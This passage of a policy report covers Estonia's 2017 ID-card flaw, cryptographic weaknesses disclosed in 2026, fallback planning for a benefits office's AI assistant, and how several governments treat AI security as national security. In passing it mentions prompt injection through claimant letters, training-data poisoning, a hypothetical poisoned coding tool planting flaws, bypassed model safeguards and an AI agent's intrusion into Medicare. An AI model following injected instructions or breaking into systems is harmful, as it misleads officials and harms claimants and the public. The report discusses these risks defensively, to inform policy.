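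The chip could also use elliptic curves, a kind of cryptography that the flaw didn't affect. Cybernetica, which helped move the cards to elliptic curves, estimates that physically replacing the cards would have taken at least a year. Mobile-ID had switched to elliptic curves some years earlier, so most of the software that checks signatures already supported them. Because the Board had suspended the certificates rather than revoking them, people could renew their cards from home.

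The system for updating cards remotely had also handled two earlier waves of updates, including one in 2017 to replace certificates that relied on an outdated algorithm, according to a University of Tartu course page. But neither had prepared it for so many people at once. ERR News reported that it could serve only about 1,000 people at a time, and it ran into technical problems as soon as the main wave began. The police extended their opening hours and set up temporary service points in shopping centres, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

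By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use. The state then revoked the certificates of nearly 300,000 other cards, most of which nobody had used online for a year.

RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reports that neither the supplier nor the official international channels had warned Estonia about the vulnerability in its eID card. The card gave access to almost 5,000 public and private services, and for most of them, meeting in person and signing on paper was no longer an acceptable alternative. A digital state can't assume that it will be able to go back to paper in an emergency, because the offices, forms and staff may no longer exist.

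In a later supplier failure, the manufacturer had generated the keys of some cards outside the chip, where it could have kept copies, and the Board had to replace almost 12,500 cards (*ID.ee's The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*). Security researcher Arnis Paršovs found in his thesis, described on the University of Tartu's computer science blog, that similar incidents kept recurring because nobody had investigated the earlier ones well enough.

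### Weak mathematics in December 2026

The 2017 problem was in how one company's chips used RSA, which was itself sound. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement from Anthropic (2026), researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

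The companies didn't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, the cost of an attack or exact dates. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Prince is an informed outsider, and his advice doesn't disclose what the companies found. If he is right, Estonia couldn't protect itself again by switching from RSA to elliptic curves, as it did in 2017. A weakness in elliptic curves would affect both Mobile-ID and the updated cards, even though they were separate products.

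The post-quantum replacements are also open to doubt. That same week, Anthropic had published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company sees no practical way to break them but is somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described a serious attack on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme that no live system used.

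The US National Security Agency (NSA) is urging a rapid move to post-quantum algorithms, which surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier because the algorithms are relatively new (Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) argues that better algorithms already exist and that industry needs to deploy them quickly. These views are compatible. A state should move to the new algorithms soon, but build its systems so that it can replace those algorithms too.

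### What replaceable cryptography requires

A state first has to know where it uses each algorithm. In its advisory of 2 December, the NSA tells operators of national security systems to make this inventory and decide what to do with equipment that nobody can update. In Estonia, the inventory would include ID-cards, Mobile-ID, X-Road's gateways and every service that checks a signature.

The next requirement is an alternative that is already in place. *Toppan develops post-quantum smart card for government, healthcare IDs* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a card that carries post-quantum algorithms alongside RSA and elliptic curves. If services accept a signature made with any one of these algorithms, an attacker needs to break only the weakest, but if they require an old and a new signature together, the attacker has to break both.

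The state also needs an update system that can handle a million cards, and contracts that oblige suppliers to help at short notice. Cybernetica recommended both after 2017. Estonia began issuing a new generation of cards in June 2026 under an eight-year contract with Thales, according to WebWire's *Estonia raises the bar for secure digital identity in Europe*. It matters a great deal whether those cards can receive a new algorithm remotely.

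Old documents also need protection. In 2017, time-stamps could show that someone had signed a contract before the flaw became known. But time-stamps also rely on cryptography, and prove nothing once an attacker can forge them. If an algorithm is failing, the state has to stamp its archives again with a stronger one before forgery becomes possible. The state cannot protect confidential data that an adversary has already intercepted and stored, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting data in this way.

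Estonia's Police and Border Guard Board expects to be ready for quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030 and says that cards already issued remain secure and valid until they expire, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by mid-2027, though companies can update servers faster than a state can replace ID cards. If a card issued in 2029 is valid for five years, its owner could be using the old cryptography until 2034. The Board may well be right that existing cards are secure, but outsiders can't check this while the affected algorithms remain secret.

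### A benefits office without its AI

The doctrine treats benefits as a single service that may stop for hours or days, but an agency needs to plan for each step separately because some steps can wait much longer than others. For the Unemployment Insurance Fund, with the letter-reading assistant from the earlier example, a plan might look like this.

| Step | How long it may stop | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
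| Answering questions by chatbot | Several days | Web pages and a phone line |
| Estimating who will find work | Weeks | Job counsellors' own judgement |
| Summarising letters | Days | Officers, starting with urgent cases |
| Receiving new claims | About a day | Phone and office staff, who date the claim from first contact |
| Deciding claims | A few days | Officers applying the written rule |
| Paying approved benefits | Not past payment day | The last approved payment list, with corrections later |

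Payments should therefore run separately from the AI and from online claims. The British benefits department kept most of its payments going this way during the attack of November 2026. If the employment register is also unavailable, the Fund's officers can't apply the rule either. In such cases, the law could allow a provisional payment, which the Fund would check once the register was available again.

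Having enough officers is much harder than listing them in the last column. Suppose the Fund receives 400 letters per working day, and each officer spends seven hours a day on letters. An officer needs two minutes per letter with the assistant and ten without it. Two officers can then handle 420 letters a day with the assistant but only 84 without it, which would leave 316 unread every day.

After a five-day outage, 1,580 letters are waiting. Once the assistant is working again, the two officers can clear only 20 more letters a day than arrive, so they need 79 working days, or almost four months, to catch up. To avoid any backlog, the Fund would need ten trained officers during the outage. It could borrow the other eight from less urgent work, but only if it had trained them beforehand and given them access to the files.

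People also lose skills they don't use. Raieste and colleagues argue that a fallback should be in routine use, because one that nobody has run is only "a hope". The Fund could have officers read 20 randomly chosen letters a day without the assistant's summary, then compare their results with the assistant's. This would take part of a third officer's time, but it would keep officers in practice and measure the assistant's accuracy.

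The comparison would reveal widespread faults fairly quickly. If an update made the assistant misread one letter in a hundred, a week's sample of 100 letters would have a 63% chance of including at least one misread letter, and two weeks' samples would have an 87% chance. But a single doctored letter would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample. To catch such a letter, the Fund still has to compare each proposed reason for dismissal with the register and let claimants challenge decisions easily.

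When the Fund finds a fault, it has to identify everyone affected. To do this, it must keep the same records for every case that it keeps for incidents, plus the register entry and the officer's decision. It can then list all the cases that the faulty version handled and decide them again under the written rule. People who received too little should get the difference without a new claim, and anyone who missed an appeal deadline because of the error should get a new deadline. The Fund should add a correction to the register rather than delete the false entry, then tell every agency that had fetched that entry.

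### Copies abroad

Some failures could destroy the data itself. Raieste, Rebane and colleagues (2024), in *Government Resilience in the Digital Age*, imagine a war or natural disaster that wrecks a country's data centres and makes much of its territory uninhabitable. They want the state to be able to keep updating its records of citizens and property from elsewhere. For this purpose, Estonia keeps copies of important registers in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg with treaty protection similar to an embassy's.

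A copy stored abroad would have saved the South Korean civil servants' files that burned in 2025. It protects less against tampering, because a copy that updates continuously also receives false entries. The state therefore needs to keep older versions too. Running services from abroad is harder than storing data there, because people would also need a working login, a network connection and officials able to make decisions.

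### Evidence and costs

The 2017 case is good evidence that a state should have alternatives, but not that a state with alternatives would survive an attack. Researchers warned Estonia of the flaw before any known exploitation, which gave it two months to write an update. The doctrine is meant for attackers who give no warning and adapt to each defensive move. No country is known to have lost its main digital identity system to such an attacker, or to have run its government from a data embassy.

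Estonia had a smaller failure on 17 December 2025, when a configuration error briefly interrupted the national login service and parts of X-Road at the same time. This suggests that Estonia has not yet separated its layers as the doctrine requires. Someone who could cause the same error deliberately might make the interruption last longer.

Redundancy also has a cost in security. A second login method makes lockouts much rarer, just as a second language model makes outages rarer, but an attacker needs to break only one of the two. If the attacker has an independent chance *q* of breaking each, the chance of breaking at least one is

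1 − (1 − *q*)² ≈ 2*q*

when *q* is small. The second method therefore nearly doubles the risk of impersonation. If it is weaker than the first, the risk grows by more. Paršovs considers the ID-card much safer in several respects than Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, through which phishing attacks were taking money from dozens of people every month. A state could reduce this risk by limiting what people can do with the weaker method, such as allowing them to claim a benefit but not to change the account that receives it.

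Raieste and colleagues don't estimate what their policies would cost. Each fallback needs maintenance, audits, rehearsals and trained people, and will look like waste in years when little goes wrong. A government should get cost estimates from someone who, unlike Nortal, isn't selling the systems, probably starting with the login service, since almost everything else depends on it. Nortal's involvement doesn't make the advice wrong, and the officials and bankers who co-wrote it have to deal with the consequences of bad security.

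## How have governments made AI security a national-security matter?

Governments have made AI security a national-security matter by giving security agencies a role in testing AI models and writing AI into cyber security law. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own AI Security Institute, according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI models are powerful enough for the government to examine before release.

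### What the label changes

Suppose Estonia's data protection authority finds that an agency's chatbot leaks personal data. The authority applies a published law and gives written reasons, and the agency can challenge the decision in court. If the government treated the chatbot as a national security threat, a minister or an intelligence agency might decide instead, using powers that lawmakers wrote for other dangers. The evidence, and perhaps the criteria, could be secret. The supplier could still sue, but judges tend to defer to governments on security, and the supplier might never see the evidence against it.

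In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's newest models offline. The department used export law and didn't publish its letter.

A security agency's involvement doesn't always bring powers to compel compliance. Britain's NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, yet most of its work on AI consists of advice that anyone may ignore. Comparing governments therefore requires looking at the instruments they use and what happens to those who don't comply.

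### American testing before release

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with a statement by Trump that calls technological dominance "a national security imperative". The plan makes recommendations to agencies and binds no company. It gives much of the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI is to work with developers to examine the most advanced models and to help incident-response teams prepare for AI. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* notes that the plan also mentions data poisoning and privacy attacks as risks.

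In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's section on testing because it recognised that the most powerful systems might soon pose new security risks. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that CAISI can't issue regulations, though its findings could lead to some. The plan also has CAISI check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which extends its idea of security beyond protection from hackers.

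The government went further after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the following process:

1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures what models can do in cyber operations.
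2. The NSA director uses it to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that volunteers gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model next.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Some summaries, including PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), incorrectly place it before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

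The order states that its section on models does not authorise a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA director has misjudged its model would need another legal ground to sue.

Another part of the order, on defence, directs the US cyber security agency CISA to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. These measures could matter more to a benefits office than the tests of new models, but the order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funding for the clearinghouse.

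The research service also sees a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, meaning protection from outside threats. Trump had revoked his predecessor's broader order on his first day back in office in January 2025. PPC Land considers the new review similar in structure to the mandatory one he abolished. The White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models, saying "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation, as quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

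### Voluntary review or licence

Critics say that the voluntary review works as a licence, pointing mainly to the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The export order came three days after the release. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with the government. On 8 July, 12 days after this limited release, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

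The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is critical of the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Adam Conner wrote both this piece and the article in the legal journal Lawfare that makes the same charge in its title, so the two are not independent sources.

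Two cases are little evidence of a permanent system, and the order against Anthropic had a specific cause, since Amazon researchers had reported that they could get around the model's safeguards. Still, any developer deciding whether to volunteer now knows that the government can shut down a model within hours, so refusing would be rash, whatever the order says about licences. The critics are therefore broadly right about the most capable models. In one respect the arrangement is worse for companies than a licence, because a licensing law would normally set out the criteria, the deadline and how to appeal.

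De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that governments may reasonably review frontier AI models before release. She asks what determines whether a model is covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. In August about 100 organisations had early access, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

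The government has released very little since. It finished the framework around 1 August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued on 1 September for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but at the end of October the White House's cyber office declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It withheld all 30 records it had found, citing national security (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*).

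The risk that a government might suspend an AI model also affects customers. A witness for Legion, a company that builds on AI models, said in a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026) that the company had to make commitments without knowing whether the government might suspend a model "under criteria I cannot read". A foreign ministry that buys an American model faces the same uncertainty and has less chance of being heard.

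It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Britain's institute relies on such sharing, and Germany's will probably need it. Congress could settle these questions by law. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. It calls the Frontier Act an early attempt to address some of the problems. The act was still a proposal in early December 2026.

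### Britain's institute, agency and bill

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology ministry. It tests models with developers' consent and has no legal power to demand access or block a release. When the government renamed the institute, it said the work would focus on risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still publishes a good deal, including a study it co-wrote that found 250 documents could poison a language model. By contrast, De Mooy mentions a report that the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

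The NCSC advises organisations on threats such as prompt injection and helps them when attackers get in. It is not a regulator. Legal duties come from the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which apply to essential services such as energy, transport and water.

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to extend those duties. As introduced, the bill covers large data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and lets regulators designate critical suppliers. An affected company must send a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers can also direct a company to take specific steps when national security is at risk.

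The bill contains little that is specific to AI, which is sensible, since a stolen password is as dangerous to an AI company as to any other. Its exclusion of central government departments is harder to defend. One of them, the DWP, had to shut its online services after the attack of November 2026. The government has instead promised to hold departments to equivalent standards under its own cyber plan. But while a regulator can fine a data centre that misses the standard, other parts of government can only complain about a department that does.

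### European duties and the national-security exclusion

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as they are in use. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a letter, is an attempt by an outsider to change an output, though the article doesn't name it.

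Article 15 protects only some benefit claims. The Act lists AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, but it doesn't treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. The program that grants Estonia's unemployment benefit therefore falls outside Article 15, even though it makes the decision. An assistant that summarises letters for an officer might also fall outside it, because the Act exempts systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people. An attack on such an assistant could still cause someone to lose a benefit.

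The Act also leaves national security to the member states. It doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a state agency or a private contractor. For example, the Act doesn't cover a model that an intelligence service uses only to choose which travellers to watch, but it would apply if the service lent the model to a benefits office to look for fraud. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a national-security purpose doesn't by itself put a measure beyond EU law, so a government can't avoid the Act simply by citing national security. But people can't challenge that claim about a secret system until they find out the system exists.

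The EU has postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A ministry that buys an assistant in December 2026 has a year before the law requires the protections in Article 15, so it would do well to put them in the contract.

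The NIS2 directive, the EU's general law on cyber security, already matters more to public administration. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024. It covers central government bodies, whatever software they use, and some regional ones. They must assess risks, manage their suppliers' security, make backups and plan for crises. Managers must approve and oversee these measures. After a significant incident, the body must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

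NIS2 excludes parliaments, courts and central banks, as well as public bodies whose work is mainly in national security, defence or policing. Each country decides whether to fine public bodies, so the same failure can lead to a fine in one country but not in another. *The service doctrine*, by Kelemen, Bucko and colleagues, compares six countries' cyber security laws and cites research that finds national versions of NIS2 are diverging.

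### China's warning and its new law

China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, publicly warned about data poisoning in August 2025. It said a model's harmful output rose by 11.2% when 0.01% of its training text was false, and by 7.2% when only 0.001% was false. These percentages are hard to apply to a particular model, because the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share. The ministry also warned that false text from one model can end up in the training data of the next, and that the damage could reach finance, public security and health care.

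Western researchers would agree with most of this, but not with who defines "harmful". Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to produce content that reflects "core socialist values". A Chinese developer who cleans training data may therefore be removing an attacker's lies or true reports that the Party dislikes, with the support of the same security rules.

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. In a new article on AI, the state promises to support research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and security supervision. The article is mostly a statement of policy and contains no technical requirement comparable to Article 15. The amendments also raise penalties. An operator whose failure causes critical infrastructure to lose its main function can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about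 1.2 million euros). That is far below the maximum in the British bill, but Chinese authorities have other ways to make a company comply, including suspending its business.

### Australia and Estonia

Australia responded to the Medicare intrusion mainly with diplomacy and an investigation. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, was still investigating in late September, and three other government systems may have been affected.

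Australia had few legal tools designed for such a case. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead of a separate AI act. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators to report a serious cyber incident within 12 hours of noticing it, but that duty falls on the organisation under attack, which OpenAI was not. The government has been quicker to act against foreign products. In February 2025 it ordered federal agencies to remove the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from their devices, which required no new law.

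Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service warned state bodies about AI in its 2026 report. *Estonia needs to stay on guard, says Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service* (Alston, 2026) reports that the service considers cyberspace the greatest source of danger to the country and wants organisations that use AI to manage the risks systematically. The service is also concerned about attackers reaching allies' secrets through Estonia. This is a good reason for caution with foreign AI tools, since an official who pastes an allied document into a foreign chatbot discloses information that belongs to another country.

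The warning is general, non-binding advice. The digital ministry's November 2026 warning against three AI applications was more specific. Such a warning is easy to check and dispute because everyone can see which products it names. It leaves more to individual judgement than Australia's order, which may be a weakness while so many Estonian organisations have no internal rules for foreign AI.

### Common ground and differences

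| Government | Main instruments | Status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive Order 14409 and its testing framework | Order in force, framework unpublished | Federal agencies; developers formally volunteer |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, NCSC advice, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Bill introduced in November 2025 | Under the bill, essential services and key suppliers, but not departments |
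| European Union | AI Act, NIS2 | Article 15 applies to listed uses from December 2027; NIS2 was due in October 2024 | Developers of high-risk AI; central government and essential services |
| China | Amended Cybersecurity Law, rules on AI content | In force | Companies and state bodies that run networks |
| Australia | Critical infrastructure law, orders to agencies | In force | Infrastructure operators; federal agencies |
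| Estonia | EU law, official warnings | Warnings issued in 2026 | EU law binds; the warnings don't |

All six governments worry about the supply chain, but about different suppliers. Australia's order concerned China, while many European politicians now worry about the United States as well as China. China wants fewer foreign suppliers of any kind.

They also agree that incidents should be reported quickly. China sets the shortest deadlines, at one hour for serious incidents in critical infrastructure and four hours for most other operators. Almost all reporting duties fall on whoever runs the affected system, so they would not have revealed the Medicare intrusion any sooner. Requiring AI developers to report break-ins by their agents would fill this gap and would not require secrecy.

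Most of these governments want AI tested before people rely on it, but the tests concern different risks. The American benchmark measures the harm a model could do to other people's computers, while Article 15 concerns attacks on the AI system itself. A model could therefore be harmless by the NSA's standard and still follow any instruction in a claimant's letter.

Governments differ most in the legal force of their measures and in public oversight. The EU publishes binding rules and gives companies access to courts, but with long delays. The United States acted within days but keeps its framework secret. Kelemen and colleagues find a similar trade-off between democracies, where decisions have more legitimacy but take longer, and authoritarian states, which build up their capabilities quickly but lose public trust. The United States fits this division badly because it is a democracy that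 acted as quickly as an authoritarian state. Hungary also fits badly, because its national cyber security centre is part of a secret service and parliamentary control over the services is often only a formality.

Kelemen and colleagues also argue that public trust strengthens cyber defence, since people who trust the authorities cooperate with them. This is plausible, but their method can't establish it. They compared laws, official documents and earlier research, and did not measure how well any of the six countries withstood attacks.

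### Why companies may protect too little

The main argument for treating AI as a national-security matter is that private companies won't spend enough to resist hostile states. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with an invented case set in 2028. In it, Chinese operatives poison a popular AI programming tool, which then puts subtle flaws into the software of American banks, defence contractors and government agencies. The AI company finds out nine months later. By then, nobody can tell sound code from poisoned code, and the victims have to rebuild years of infrastructure.

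The AI company would suffer too, but most of the cost would fall on others. Suppose an attack would cause total harm *H*, of which the company bears a share *s*, and a safeguard costing *c* lowers the chance of the attack by *d*. The company gains from buying the safeguard if

*dsH* > *c*,

whereas society gains if

*dH* > *c*.

With *H* = 10 billion euros, *s* = 5% and *d* = 1%, the safeguard is worth 5 million euros to the company and 100 million to society. If it costs 20 million, the company won't buy it, even though buying it would leave society 80 million euros better off. The purchase would make financial sense for the company only if it bore at least 20% of the harm.

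This is a strong argument for government action, but not yet for putting security agencies in charge. A polluting factory also harms others, and governments deal with that through published standards, taxes and lawsuits. Making AI companies pay for more of the harm would raise *s* without any classified documents.

Companies also need government help against hostile states. A foreign intelligence service doesn't stop when an attack becomes unprofitable, and a company can neither deter it nor learn its plans. The government's own intelligence agencies can sometimes do both. They may know, for example, that a particular service is trying to recruit engineers at an AI company, but be unable to publish how they know. The company needs to know about such threats to decide what to protect.

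Under Banerjee and Aarne's proposals, the government's role could be modest. They want intelligence agencies to stage mock attacks on AI companies' infrastructure, private security firms to try to poison leading models, NIST to write voluntary standards, and the government to fund research and a centre where companies and agencies share warnings. None of this requires the power to stop a release, so someone can accept everything they say about underinvestment and still reject a secret licensing system.

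It is also doubtful that states protect systems better than companies do. Britain has admitted that its earlier plan for government cyber security failed. Intelligence agencies also have conflicting interests, because they attack foreign systems as well as defend their own. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American order has agencies assess models for both purposes. If the NSA found a serious software flaw while testing a model, it might be tempted to keep the flaw secret for its own use, which would leave every benefits office running that software exposed.

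### Secrecy and expanding powers

Some secrecy is necessary. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models to do well on it, and attackers would learn which techniques worry the government most. But an enemy would probably gain little from knowing how many models the government has examined, how long each review took or which law it relied on. The decision to withhold all 30 records suggests that the White House has not tried very hard to separate the two kinds of information.

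De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption and computer hardware have long managed this separation. The government published numerical thresholds, so companies could work out their obligations, and kept its own methods of assessment classified. AI laws have used the amount of computation in training as such a threshold. Training a model takes roughly

*C* = 6*ND*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. With 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, *C* is 3.6 × 10²⁵. The EU's threshold for extra duties is 10²⁵, and the revoked American one was 10²⁶, so the developer would know before training that its model came under the European rule and not the American one.

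Such a threshold is a crude measure of danger. De Mooy concedes that developers can stay just below it, and that better algorithms and further training can make a model more capable without crossing it. These weaknesses are the best argument for the NSA's approach, which tests what a model can do. But the two approaches are compatible. Developers could use a public threshold to tell whether to expect a review, and a classified test could inform the result.

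Mission creep is hard to prevent because each extension of a security power can look reasonable, and officials who believe in a threat will extend their powers in good faith. In *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, Komaitis (2026) argues that governments often exaggerated cyber risks to justify more control over the internet, and that AI has now made those risks real. His warning that security will take over digital policy is more persuasive because he accepts that the danger is real.

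Executive Order 14409 is fairly narrow as written, since it covers a model only because of its cyber capabilities. But officials set the threshold and can change it without telling the public. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly make a model's release depend on its political output. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the framework's secrecy would also make it hard to prove that it hasn't. A government that behaves properly has as much reason to want that proof as its critics do.

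### Favoured companies and neglected failures

National security can also serve as an excuse to favour particular companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large firms saw the American framework before it was final, while open-source developers were largely left out. A company that knows the criteria can prepare for them during training, whereas its smaller rivals have to guess. Choosing trusted partners has a similar effect, because a bank with early access can repair its systems weeks before a competitor knows what to look for.

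Komaitis argues that if a country can't get advanced defensive AI, attackers will find it an easier target and use it to reach others. In 2026, for example, the EU's cyber security agency waited three months for access to Mythos. From a narrowly American point of view, the restriction may have kept a dangerous tool from spreading. But Estonian and American networks run much of the same software, so a flaw that Europeans can't find is often present in American networks too.

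Excluding a supplier is sometimes justified. An agency can't inspect a foreign model thoroughly enough to rule out a backdoor, and the supplier's government may be able to compel it to cooperate. The case for exclusion is more convincing when a government applies the same test to every supplier, including domestic ones, and names the products that fail.

A security agency may also pay too little attention to failures that no enemy caused. Britain's institute gave up its focus on bias when it became a security institute, yet a biased model can wrongly refuse benefits to thousands of people. The outages that interrupted Estonia's government services in December 2025 involved no attacker, and a classified test of an AI model would not have prevented them.

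This neglect is avoidable. NIS2 requires organisations to prepare for all kinds of hazards, including fires, power cuts and human error, and to report a serious outage by set deadlines whether or not an attack caused it. The directive covers an office's AI assistant and its login service alike, and a supervisor can ask to see the backup plan for both.

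## Is resilience a democratic value?

Officials increasingly defend backup plans and secure logins as a way to protect democracy, as well as to keep their offices running. Their argument has five steps:

1. People exercise many of their rights through digital services.
2. Attackers disrupt these services to make the government look incapable.
3. When services fail, people lose trust in the government.
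4. A democratic government needs that trust, because it governs by consent.
5. So a government that keeps its services working, and tells the truth about them, protects democracy.

Raieste and colleagues build much of their Estonian doctrine on this argument. *COVID-19* (2020), a paper on information warfare, connects the argument to consent, reasoning that protecting citizens is a core task of a democratic government, so a government that seems unable to protect them loses legitimacy. Lost trust can also cause practical problems. A census, for example, works only if people are willing to answer it, and Carnegie Endowment (2020) lists it first among the trust-dependent institutions that need more attention.

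Estonians exercise rights online, including the right to vote, and by 2017, 98% of them had an ID-card, according to Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017). Attackers' motives are harder to establish, and many attackers only want money. But the conclusion doesn't depend on motives, since claimants can't use a benefits website that is down, whether the cause is a fire or an attack. The claims about trust and consent matter more and are the most doubtful.

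### Means, condition or end

Calling resilience a democratic value can mean that it is a way to secure people's rights, that a government needs it to be legitimate, or that it is good in itself.

Resilience is easy to justify as a means to rights. The woman who has lost her job has a legal right to unemployment benefit, but the right does her no good in a month when she can't claim it. This is true whoever caused the failure and whatever she thinks of the government afterwards. This justification also has a natural limit. If she can claim just as easily by phone, a broken website inconveniences her but leaves her right intact.

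The claim about legitimacy needs more support, because it assumes that failures reduce trust and that lost trust weakens consent. Raieste and colleagues write that a parliamentary democracy's legitimacy rests "on a single condition", namely that citizens believe the machinery of the state works as advertised. This is too strong, because a fairly elected government is still legitimate during a power cut, and a government that cancelled elections wouldn't become legitimate by providing excellent online services. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that some systems, such as the electoral roll and the vote count, are part of how people give their consent. If someone corrupts these, citizens have good reason to doubt the result, however they feel about it.

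None of the five steps supports the idea that resilience is good in itself, because they all treat it as useful for something else. The idea would also mean, oddly, that a censorship system that survived every attack was better in one respect than one that kept crashing, although most people who care about democracy would prefer the one that crashed.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's work offers a better defence of this idea. He argues that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. If a foreign government could stop Estonia's elections whenever it liked, Estonians would govern themselves only with its permission. Protection against such interference would then be part of self-government and would have value even in years without an attack. This seems right, but it makes resilience valuable only where people already govern themselves. The same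 reasoning applies to a state's own cyber defenders, who could also interfere with citizens at will if nobody could stop them.

### The doctrine's sixth policy

Raieste and colleagues recognise this danger. They think an attacker can win either by spreading enough doubt about the government or by provoking it into becoming a surveillance state. Their sixth policy is meant to prevent both, and its main commitments are these:

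- Public bodies and essential operators disclose material incidents within 24 hours, using templates they have rehearsed with the regulator and the press.
- Each ministry has one official channel, which it advertises and rehearses before every electoral cycle, so that people can check whether a video of a minister is real.
- Citizens can check at any time which officials have opened their records, on what date and under what law. Estonia has offered such a log since 2017.
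- Independent overseers can inspect every defensive tool that affects citizens and recommend its suspension, and developers leave out surveillance features that the tool doesn't need.

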